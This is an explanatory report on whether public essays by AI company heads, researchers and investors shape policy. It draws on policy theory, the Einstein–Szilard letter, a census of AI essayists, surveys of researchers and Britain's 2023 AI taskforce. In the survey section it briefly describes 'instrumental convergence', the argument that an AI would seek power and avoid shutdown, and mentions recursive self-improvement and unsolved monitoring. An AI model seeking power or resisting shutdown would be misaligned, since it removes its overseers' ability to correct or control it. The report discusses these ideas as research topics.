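# Essays by leading AI researchers, executives and investors, and their effect on policy

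## How an essay could change a decision, and how to tell whether it did

Some people who build and finance artificial intelligence also write long essays about it for the public, including Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI; and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Their essays discuss how AI may affect the economy, security and ordinary life, and how governments and companies should respond. Some later decisions closely resemble what the writers asked for, but this is weak evidence that the essays caused them. People in the writers' position also lobby, fund campaigns and meet heads of government, and officials often have their own reasons for a decision.

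In this report, a substantive essay is a signed, public text of roughly 1,500 words or more that makes an argument about the consequences of AI. The length is a working convention that excludes social media posts, interviews and most product announcements. Unlike an essay, which can be persuasive even if its author is unknown, an open letter is a short public statement whose force comes mainly from who signed it. Policy includes what governments decide (laws, executive orders, new agencies, budgets) and what AI companies decide about their own development work, such as when to train a model and whether to release it. When a chief executive publishes an essay and the company then acts on it, the essay's effect is harder to judge, because the author is also the decision-maker and may only be announcing what the company had already settled.

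### Five kinds of effect

The smallest effect an essay can have is to get officials' attention, so that they read it, mention it in a speech or call a hearing on its subject. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for changing which problems officials attend to, as distinct from what they decide. Many ideas get attention but are never adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats the two phases separately and counts an idea as adopted only when officials have chosen it over competing ideas and formally made it policy.

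An essay has more influence if officials start to describe the problem in its terms, because those terms carry assumptions. A minister who speaks of a "race", for example, has partly accepted that somebody must win it. A government may also appoint the author as an official or adviser. This gives the author a say in later decisions, but the appointment may reward a reputation the author had long before the essay. Governments adopt an essay's proposals less often, but this effect is more concrete because a reader can compare the essay with the statute. Even then, officials may already have been planning the same measure.

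The hardest effect to show is that an essay changed a decision, which is what most people mean by influence. Nobody can observe this directly, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the essay.

Scholars of research use have ranked effects similarly. Landry (2001) treated research use as a process with many stages. But the five effects of an essay need not come in order. A minister who finds an essay convincing may change a decision without quoting it or meeting its author.

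### Kingdon and Weiss on how policy changes

The American political scientist John Kingdon studied health and transport policy in Washington and distrusted the notion of "an idea whose time has come". His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, is one of the most cited accounts of how proposals become policy. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes a model in which problems, proposals and politics develop more or less independently. Problems compete for attention, and people in power notice only a tiny fraction of them. Specialists develop proposals slowly, amending one another's ideas and gradually getting used to them. Politics, which includes the national mood, interest groups and changes of government, determines whether anyone in office has a motive to act. Policy changes markedly only when all three come together, during what Kingdon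 called a window of opportunity.

These windows are short. Attention often moves elsewhere before officials can work out a solution from scratch, and according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone can use them. The people who succeed, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", prepare a solution in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

An essayist can help at two points in this scheme, by drawing attention to a problem or by circulating a detailed proposal before officials need one. Essayists have much less control over the elections, wars and accidents that can open a policy window. An essay that appears just as a window opens will tend to look more influential than it was, because the event that opened it would have sent officials looking for proposals anyway.

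Kingdon's model is so flexible that an analyst can explain almost any law, once it has passed, as the meeting of three streams. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies, most of them from a specialist's list of good applications, and found that few made sophisticated use of the theory. The model is useful for generating rival explanations of a particular case, but it offers little help in choosing between them. It may also make change look too gradual. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who built on Kingdon's work, found that long periods of stability sometimes end in sudden change, especially where decision-makers have little commitment to existing policy. Policymakers had few established AI rules to defend in the early 2020s, so the faster pattern could well apply to AI regulation.

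Evaluators of public programmes expect their findings to inform decisions, but "we are often disappointed", wrote Carol Weiss, a sociologist at Harvard, in *Evaluation for Decisions*. This expectation rests on the assumption that an official has a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise that picture as too linear. Weiss concluded in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted by Carrie Conaway). Weiss called this the enlightenment function of research. It works over years by changing what officials take for granted, and they often cannot say which study was responsible. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) distinguished seven ways of understanding the use of research.

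Weiss was writing about social science, not essays by the heads of AI companies, who have a large stake in the outcome. But the mechanism Weiss described does not depend on the text being research. If it operates here, an essay could matter a good deal and leave no trace in any bill, which makes a claim of diffuse influence very hard to refute. Anyone who makes such a claim should at least point to something datable, such as a term or framing that officials used after the essay but not before.

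### Four tests of causation

Experimenters can measure whether written arguments sway policymakers on average, but nobody can rerun a single historical decision. To study single cases, political scientists use process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of stated hypotheses. The method distinguishes four kinds of test by how much the evidence can prove. A "straw in the wind" makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing does not confirm it. A "smoking gun" confirms a hypothesis, but its absence does not rule the hypothesis out. "Doubly decisive" evidence confirms one hypothesis and eliminates its rivals, but it is rarely found in politics.

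Four practical tests follow for essays.

An essay can only have caused a decision if it reached the decision-makers before they made up their minds, which may have been months before the public announcement. Timing is therefore a hoop test. Failing it rules the essay out as a cause, but passing it is very weak evidence of influence, because many other things also came before the decision.

The more unusual the content that an essay and a policy share, the stronger the evidence that the essay influenced the policy. If an essayist calls for "safety testing" and a government then introduces safety testing, the match is weak evidence. An odd numerical threshold or a copied mistake would be close to conclusive, unless both texts took it from a third document.

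Testimony is what decision-makers said about their reasons. Private notes from the time deserve more trust than memoirs, and memoirs more trust than praise given to an essay at a conference. Politicians may credit a famous author to gain prestige, or deny an influence that would embarrass them. If Weiss is right, even honest officials may not know what influenced them.

Testing rival explanations takes the most work. An investigator has to identify what else could have produced the decision, then look for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. For example, an essay and a crisis can both contribute to a decision. It is then useful to ask whether the crisis would have been enough without the essay.

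### The Einstein–Szilard letter of 1939

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, about the possibility of a uranium bomb. The letter is a useful case because the archives are open and many people believe it changed history. However, it was private and about 500 words long, so it was neither an open letter nor a substantive essay. The Library of Congress, in *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020), says it "led to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

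Two decisions are at issue. Roosevelt created a small uranium committee in October 1939, and the government decided in steps, between October 1941 and December 1942, to build a bomb. The sums below come from *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote in 1945. The last row is the exception, and comes from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), by the chief historian of the US Department of Energy.

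| Date | Step | Money |
|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | Roosevelt appoints the Advisory Committee on Uranium | none |
| February 1940 | Army and Navy transfer funds for materials | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | Columbia University receives the first contract under a new defence research committee | $40,000 |
| November 1941 | Sixteen approved projects to date | about $300,000 in total |
| December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | $500 million, later more than $2 billion |

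The timing fits well with the idea that the letter led to the committee. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, took it to the White House on 11 October 1939. The President was noncommittal that day but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt wrote to Einstein on 19 October that a committee now existed, and it met two days later. For the bomb programme, the timing shows only that the letter came first, by more than two years. In November 1941 the uranium projects were still small compared with radar. By Smyth's account, a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

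The government's response matched the physicists' proposals less closely than is often believed. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, suggested that Roosevelt choose a trusted person, perhaps without official standing, to keep in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium ore and speed up experiments with money from private donors. The letter did not propose that the government build a bomb. Roosevelt set up a more formal body, a committee of one civilian official and two military officers. On 1 November it recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. A few days earlier Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, had described an experiment with about 100 metric tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. The committee adopted the physicists' choice of materials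 but wanted the graphite for a preliminary measurement. Szilard and two colleagues attended the first meeting without becoming members, and in 1940 Vannevar Bush, who headed the new defence research committee, barred foreign-born scientists from membership.

The plan that Bush took to Roosevelt in October 1941 had a different source, the July 1941 report of a British scientific committee codenamed MAUD. The committee had grown out of a memorandum that two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote in March 1940. Its report estimated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and that it could fit on existing aircraft and be ready in roughly two years. Einstein had thought such bombs might be too heavy to carry by air. An American review in May 1941 had expected no bomb before 1945, which did little to persuade Bush. Bush saw a draft of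 the British report in July, his deputy James Conant received the official version on 3 October, and Bush briefed the President six days later.

Testimony supports the same conclusion. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, Bush (1942) told the President that he had expedited the work on instructions given at the 9 October briefing on American and British research. Testimony about the 1939 committee includes Roosevelt's reply to Einstein and Sachs's recollection that the President wanted "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". In Sachs's account, Roosevelt recognised a danger but did not choose a programme to meet it, which is close to what Weiss described. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the remark on the blog Nuclear Secrecy, warns against relying too heavily on any of this evidence, because Roosevelt wrote little down and his advisers, especially Bush, liked to present their own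 ideas as the President's.

The physicists had already approached the Navy without Einstein's name. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for Enrico Fermi to meet its officials, who politely expressed interest and asked to hear more. This suggests that Einstein's name helped bring about the committee, but the comparison is imperfect, because by October there was a war in Europe and Sachs could speak to the President in person. Sachs read aloud from his own covering letter and summarised Einstein's main points, so he may have influenced the decision as much as Einstein's text did. Still, it is reasonable to credit the letter and Sachs together with a committee that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

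For the bomb programme, the rival explanations are much stronger: the British findings, the fear of a German bomb and, from December 1941, American entry into the war. In Kingdon's terms, Einstein had helped to raise a problem, but officials had no proposal they believed in until the British supplied one. Wellerstein thinks that without the letter "it isn't clear that anything would be terribly different" about the making of the bomb. Gosling agrees that no single decision created the project, but sees the approval of December 1942 as following logically from Roosevelt's first tentative steps in 1939. The evidence here better supports Wellerstein. The letter did begin a sequence, but it mattered to the outcome only if the later steps depended on it. By early 1941 the uranium committee had failed to convince the scientists in charge that a bomb was worth attempting, and Bush and others then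 took over its work.

Both the government and Einstein stood to gain from overstating what the letter had done. The government helped spread the legend by inserting copies of the letter into many early printings of Smyth's history. Wellerstein sees this as self-justification, because it would be hard to object to the bomb if Einstein, a famous pacifist, had thought it necessary. The story also magnified Einstein's importance.

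## Which leading figures in AI write essays, and what they write about

### Wiener, Good, Weizenbaum and Joy

Scientists argued publicly about intelligent machines decades before anyone sold them. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned in *Science* that machines could act faster than people could correct them, so people would have to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play checkers, replied in the same journal that September that a machine has no will of its own and can only carry out human intentions. People who disagree about AI control today often start from roughly these two positions.

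In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided people could keep it under control. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process could involve people, AI agents and automated tests working together in a loop, not only one program rewriting its own code. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently. AI companies are now starting to pursue it, and Conitzer believes nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

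Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, argued in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should keep certain tasks, such as judging and counselling, even if computers could do them. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed when users confided in it and some psychiatrists imagined automated therapy.

Bill Joy was closer to today's essayists than Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum, who had no AI products to sell. In April 2000 Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, calling on scientists to give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. No government adopted that proposal, but the essay may have influenced American law. The nanotechnology act of December 2003 required the federal research programme to consider,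 among other social concerns, the use of nanotechnology to develop AI that exceeds human capacity. The clause is unusual for a nanotechnology law, and Joy had linked the two fields in a similar way. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil had also linked them, and he testified to the House Science Committee in April 2003, so the similarity doesn't show that the clause came from Joy's essay.

### A census of 22 people

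The census below selects people mainly by position, because a list of famous AI essayists would not show how common essay writing is. It covers the heads of seven frontier labs in mid-2026, a senior scientist from each of four of those labs, and everyone who since 2018 has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on AI. It also includes six people chosen by judgement rather than by rule: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its public-benefit work, and five prominent investors who have backed OpenAI.

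Each person's entry reflects the most substantial text found up to November 2026. "Essay" includes books, but only those texts that are about the consequences of AI. This excludes Richard Sutton's well-known "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), which is about research methods. "Joint" means the person has put their name to joint papers or open letters but has no such essay of their own, and "short" means the person has only posts, talks and interviews.

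The table includes two statements. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

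| Person | Position | Result | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Head, OpenAI | Essay | Several, on wealth and superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei | Head, Anthropic | Essay | Several, on benefits, risks and pacing |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head, Meta | Essay | On open-source AI, 2024 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Head, Microsoft AI | Essay | On AI that seems conscious, 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis | Head, Google DeepMind | Joint | 2023 extinction statement; many interviews |
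| Elon Musk | Head, xAI | Joint | Open letters; many posts |
| Ilya Sutskever | Head, Safe Superintelligence | Joint | Short joint posts while at OpenAI |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Essay | On alignment and pacing, 2026 |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer, Anthropic | Joint | *Pacing the Frontier*; joint papers |
| Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | Joint | Joint papers on AI capability and safety |
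| Shengjia Zhao | Chief scientist, Meta AI | Joint | *Pacing the Frontier*, with a short comment |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic | Essay | Newsletter; text of a speech, 2025 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award 2018 | Essay | Several, on catastrophic risk |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award 2018 | Joint | Joint article on extreme risks, 2024; many interviews |
| Yann LeCun | Turing Award 2018 | Joint | Joint articles; many posts |
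| Richard Sutton | Turing Award 2024 | Joint | Joint paper on learning from experience, 2025; talks |
| Andrew Barto | Turing Award 2024 | Short | Interviews |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | Essay | Manifestos against restricting AI |
| Vinod Khosla | Khosla Ventures | Essay | On jobs and abundance, 2024 |
| Reid Hoffman | Greylock | Essay | Books on living with AI |
| Masayoshi Son | SoftBank | Short | Speeches and interviews |
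| Josh Kushner | Thrive Capital | Short | Interviews |

Ten of the 22 figures have published a substantive essay, nine have only joint texts or signatures, and three have only short statements. The entries without an essay are less certain, because one overlooked text would change them.

Company heads are more likely than their scientists to have published an essay. Four of the seven heads have done so, compared with one of the four senior scientists and one of the five Turing Award winners. Nine of the ten essayists work for AI companies or invest in them. The exception is Bengio, a professor who founded a non-profit to develop safer AI. Hinton is as well known as any of the essayists for warning about AI, but he has done so in interviews and in pieces written with co-authors.

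An essay gives a chief executive control over the wording, the length and the date of publication. In *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, Weinberg describes Amodei as an awkward interviewee who habitually puts the highest-stakes messages into essays on a personal website. Musk has less need for essays because he owns a social network.

### What the essays propose and what they leave out

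Most of the ten writers discuss some of the same topics: how capable AI will become, what it will do to work and wealth, whether people can control it, and competition with China. They disagree most about whether governments should restrain AI development.

Four of the ten have made a proposal specific enough to adopt, meaning that it specifies who should do what clearly enough for a reader to check later whether they did it. Altman proposed an annual tax on large companies and land, and Amodei has asked for transparency laws and controls on chip exports. Bengio (2023), in the *Journal of Democracy*, proposed an international network of non-profit laboratories to study safe AI and defences against dangerous systems. Suleyman proposed that companies should not claim that their systems are conscious or design them to seem so.

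The other six mostly offer forecasts or general positions. Khosla estimated in 2024 that AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs and thought a universal basic income might become necessary, but did not say how to fund it. Hoffman, in *Superagency* (2025, with Greg Beato), favours releasing AI widely and correcting its faults as people use it. In his 2025 speech, Clark asked the companies for little more than openness, yet David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering.

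*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on OpenAI's website on 6 September 2026, comes closer to a usable proposal. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki warns that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), paraphrases him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed" and calling for international coordination to enforce formal safety bars. "As needed" lets OpenAI decide when to hold back, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept its word.

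Andreessen and Zuckerberg mainly ask governments not to restrict AI development or open models. A government can easily satisfy this request by doing nothing, but the essays' influence is then hard to trace, because the government might have done nothing even if its officials had never read them.

The ten writers say much less about biased systems, consent for the use of training data, or the working conditions of the people who label it. They also rarely discuss Weizenbaum's question of which tasks people should keep for themselves. Few discuss their own companies' interests at length. Zuckerberg is an exception, with a section on why open models are good for Meta, though a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, complains that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying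 lobbyists "to do the very opposite". His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

### What ordinary researchers write in their papers

Tens of thousands of people do AI research, and most of what they publish is technical papers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examines how researchers justify their work in such papers. The team annotated, sentence by sentence, 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. They identified 59 values that the researchers presented as good. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89% and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% of the papers connected the research to a social need, and 1% discussed possible harm. Between the two periods, the share of papers with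 an author at a company rose from 24% to 55%.

The sample is small, and its papers all became influential, so they may not be typical. Conference papers also have little room for social argument, so a researcher who leaves it out may still hold strong opinions.

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and both good and bad consequences for society. By the organisers' count, about 9% of submissions had no statement, and the average length was 168 words. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 and found that the statements covered privacy, labour and the environment, among other subjects, but varied widely in how specific they were. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues compiled the statements from all the accepted papers so that others could compare regions, employers and fields. In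 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about negative effects. Researchers can evidently write about consequences when a conference requires it, but short statements attached to technical papers to satisfy a rule were unlikely to reach officials.

### What surveys of researchers have found

Surveys are a better guide than essays to what researchers think. In autumn 2019, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 replied. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority, and 59% thought that institutions should review research for possible harm before publication. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said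 they would speak out in the media or online. People often overstate their courage in such answers, so the true share who would speak out is probably lower.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave it at least 10%. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The spread of false information was a substantial or extreme concern for 86%. Asked about the pace of AI progress, 35% preferred it slower, 27% at its current speed and 38% faster.

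The wording of the questions strongly affected the forecasts. Respondents saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated only by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. They also expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. An OpenAI model proved one of them in September 2026, Axios reported. Such surveys record what researchers believed at the time, and officials should not treat them as reliable predictions.

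In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as prophets and hides the variety of their concerns. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the earlier survey. For their own survey, in the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. In answer to an open question about the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the British public.

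The two results conflict less than the dispute suggests, because someone may think extinction 5% likely and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers, since they counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately. Together these come to at most 12%, which is still a small minority. The study also had a low response rate. The reported 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses analysed come to about 4% of those invited, and researchers with strong views may well be overrepresented. The earlier survey may well have the same bias, although the later journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describes steps to limit bias and a check on who took part.

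When the first results of the 2024 survey appeared, the survey team said that researchers' varied views were "currently drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). The census supports the team on who does the writing. But Andreessen and Hoffman are much more optimistic than Bengio, and some respondents worried about hype, so the essayists are not simply more alarmed than other researchers. The two groups differ most clearly in subject matter, since many researchers put misinformation and misuse first, while most of the essays treat them as side issues.

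A smaller study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), suggests that differences in knowledge explain part of the disagreement over risk. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power and avoid shutdown. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may cause concern, or people who are already concerned may look for them.

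These surveys include few of the people who build frontier AI. Over three-quarters of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, nine worked for a frontier company. Opinion inside the labs seems to differ. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that staff at frontier labs regularly discussed recursive self-improvement with colleagues and that their superiors encouraged this, while the academics were systematically sceptical. Lab staff may know more about what the newest systems can do, or they may have absorbed their employers' outlook, and 25 interviews are not enough to tell which.

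Recent results are harder to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of its experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, against 42% of the public. Its panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised an earlier round, which asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario but reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The institute corrected the wording. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents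 preferred slower progress. Opinion may have shifted considerably, but different samples and questions could account for some of the gap.

### Why most researchers leave public argument to others

Employer rules may be one reason why few of the many researchers with concerns about AI write essays. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks, and six of them withheld their names.

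Such rules cannot be the whole explanation, since some employees speak freely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just announced a resignation over the race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both wrote short posts on social media. Signing a joint statement takes even less effort, and *Pacing the Frontier* carries only 76 personal comments from its 1,171 signatories. Signing it was also safer than contradicting an employer, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, because Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki had signed it too.

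Professional incentives probably matter more for researchers outside the companies. Universities and conferences reward papers, and Birhane's results show what those papers have to demonstrate. Writing an essay takes time from that work, and the essay may find few readers unless its author is already well known. Some researchers who seem silent do write for the public, but no one in government notices.

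The evidence that researchers think policy is not their job is weaker. Two-thirds of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects. But nearly a quarter of the answers to the open question concerned what users do with AI, which O'Donovan and colleagues read as some evidence of a "division of moral labour" between scientists and society. Neither result shows why a given researcher does not write essays.

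A researcher who objects alone bears all the consequences of speaking out and can expect to change little. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, tries to solve this with a conditional pledge. Researchers would stop work on AI capabilities for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the frontier labs promised to do the same.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviewed campaigns between 2013 and 2019 and found that researchers had influenced both companies and governments, mostly through open letters, boycotts and direct contact with officials. In 2018, for example, 50 researchers threatened to boycott a South Korean university over its links with an arms company, and the university soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. That April, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which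 used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In June, Google announced it would not renew the contract.

Belfield attributes these successes to a shared professional culture and to bargaining power, since companies were competing for scarce talent. On his account, Google's managers gave way because they could not easily replace the people who objected, and no essay could have achieved this by argument alone. Bad publicity was another possible cause, but the short interval and the specific demand make the employees' influence credible. Their influence also had limits. Google promised not to develop AI weapons after the Maven protest, but dropped that promise from its published principles in February 2025.

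## The warnings of spring 2023 and the British AI Safety Institute

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Within eleven weeks, an open letter had called for AI companies to pause, the investor Ian Hogarth had published an essay against the race between them, and several hundred scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI with nuclear war. On 18 June the British government made Hogarth chair of its new AI taskforce, which later became one of the first state bodies to test frontier AI. The dates and the official record support a weaker claim than that his essay changed policy within ten weeks.

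### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), the letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it, and it urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers added that the pause would apply to a very small group of projects, not to AI research in general or products already on sale.

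No lab agreed to pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so the company could probably have promised a pause without giving up much, but it did not. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, launched a new AI company in July. Some of the letter's signatures were fake, and several researchers whose work it cited said they disagreed with it.

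The Center for AI Safety's statement, published on 30 May, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it called for no specific action. *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. According to *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, they confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. Unlike the pause letter, the statement was signed by the heads of the three leading labs.

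On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in the *2023 State of the Union Address*. She then called for a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). The statement had not suggested a panel, and a politician could have used the same sentence to justify almost any other measure. The statement also cannot have prompted the European Union's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021.

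The contrast between the statement and the pause letter is weak evidence that modest requests work better than demanding ones. Officials mentioned the statement in speeches, but it required nothing of its signatories and did not commit von der Leyen to any action. The pause letter called on a few companies to give up time in a race, so its failure is not surprising. The letter may also have helped the statement by making AI risk a respectable front-page subject two months earlier.

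### Hogarth's argument

Hogarth had co-founded the music company Songkick, invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and, since 2018, co-written an annual report on the state of AI. In mid-April 2023 he published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the *Financial Times*. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligence that could learn and develop without supervision. He thought such a system could make humans obsolete or destroy them.

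Hogarth argued that AI capabilities were advancing faster than alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and capabilities had grown with it. His 2021 survey had found fewer than 100 people working on alignment at the leading labs, about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. Investors rewarded capability, and each company had persuaded itself that the world would be better off if it built advanced AI first. Many people in the labs admitted privately that they had no way to slow down together. Hogarth, who knew many of them, believed they would welcome government intervention.

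Hogarth had signed the pause letter as "a valuable first step", but his essay went further, proposing a thought experiment called "The Island", in which experts could work on God-like AI only at one sealed, highly secure site. Every other attempt would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only once they were provably safe. He also wanted a plan to turn the labs into something like Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. He disclosed a small stake in Anthropic and said he would no longer invest in companies that added to the race.

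The essay predicted that governments would probably not act until there was a catastrophe. This was wrong in Britain, where the government hired him nine weeks later although no catastrophe had occurred.

### What the government built

The government had promised in a March review of foreign and defence policy to set up a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. It said in its April announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, that the taskforce was meant to accelerate British capability. The law firm Akin Gump summarised the plan in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) as building safe and reliable models to rival ChatGPT.

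By June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. The notice of Hogarth's appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, named safety research as a key focus for the coming months. In his public call for recruits, Hogarth described the £100 million as money "to spend on AI safety". His second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, records that the research team tripled in size and that the taskforce had 11 partner organisations and had helped to set up a public supercomputer in Bristol.

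The taskforce depended on the companies for access to their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, "early or priority access", a phrase nobody had defined. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are a company's most valuable property. The labs refused, and officials dropped the request once they realised that they could run their tests through a chat interface. They privately conceded that the request had been a mistake. In the eventual compromise, the labs agreed not to log the government's tests. The testers kept classified material out of the tests by asking, for example, about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

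Hogarth had complained in his essay that only private companies could examine models before the safety training that makes them polite. British policy came closest to the essay's tougher positions with the request for model weights, which failed within weeks.

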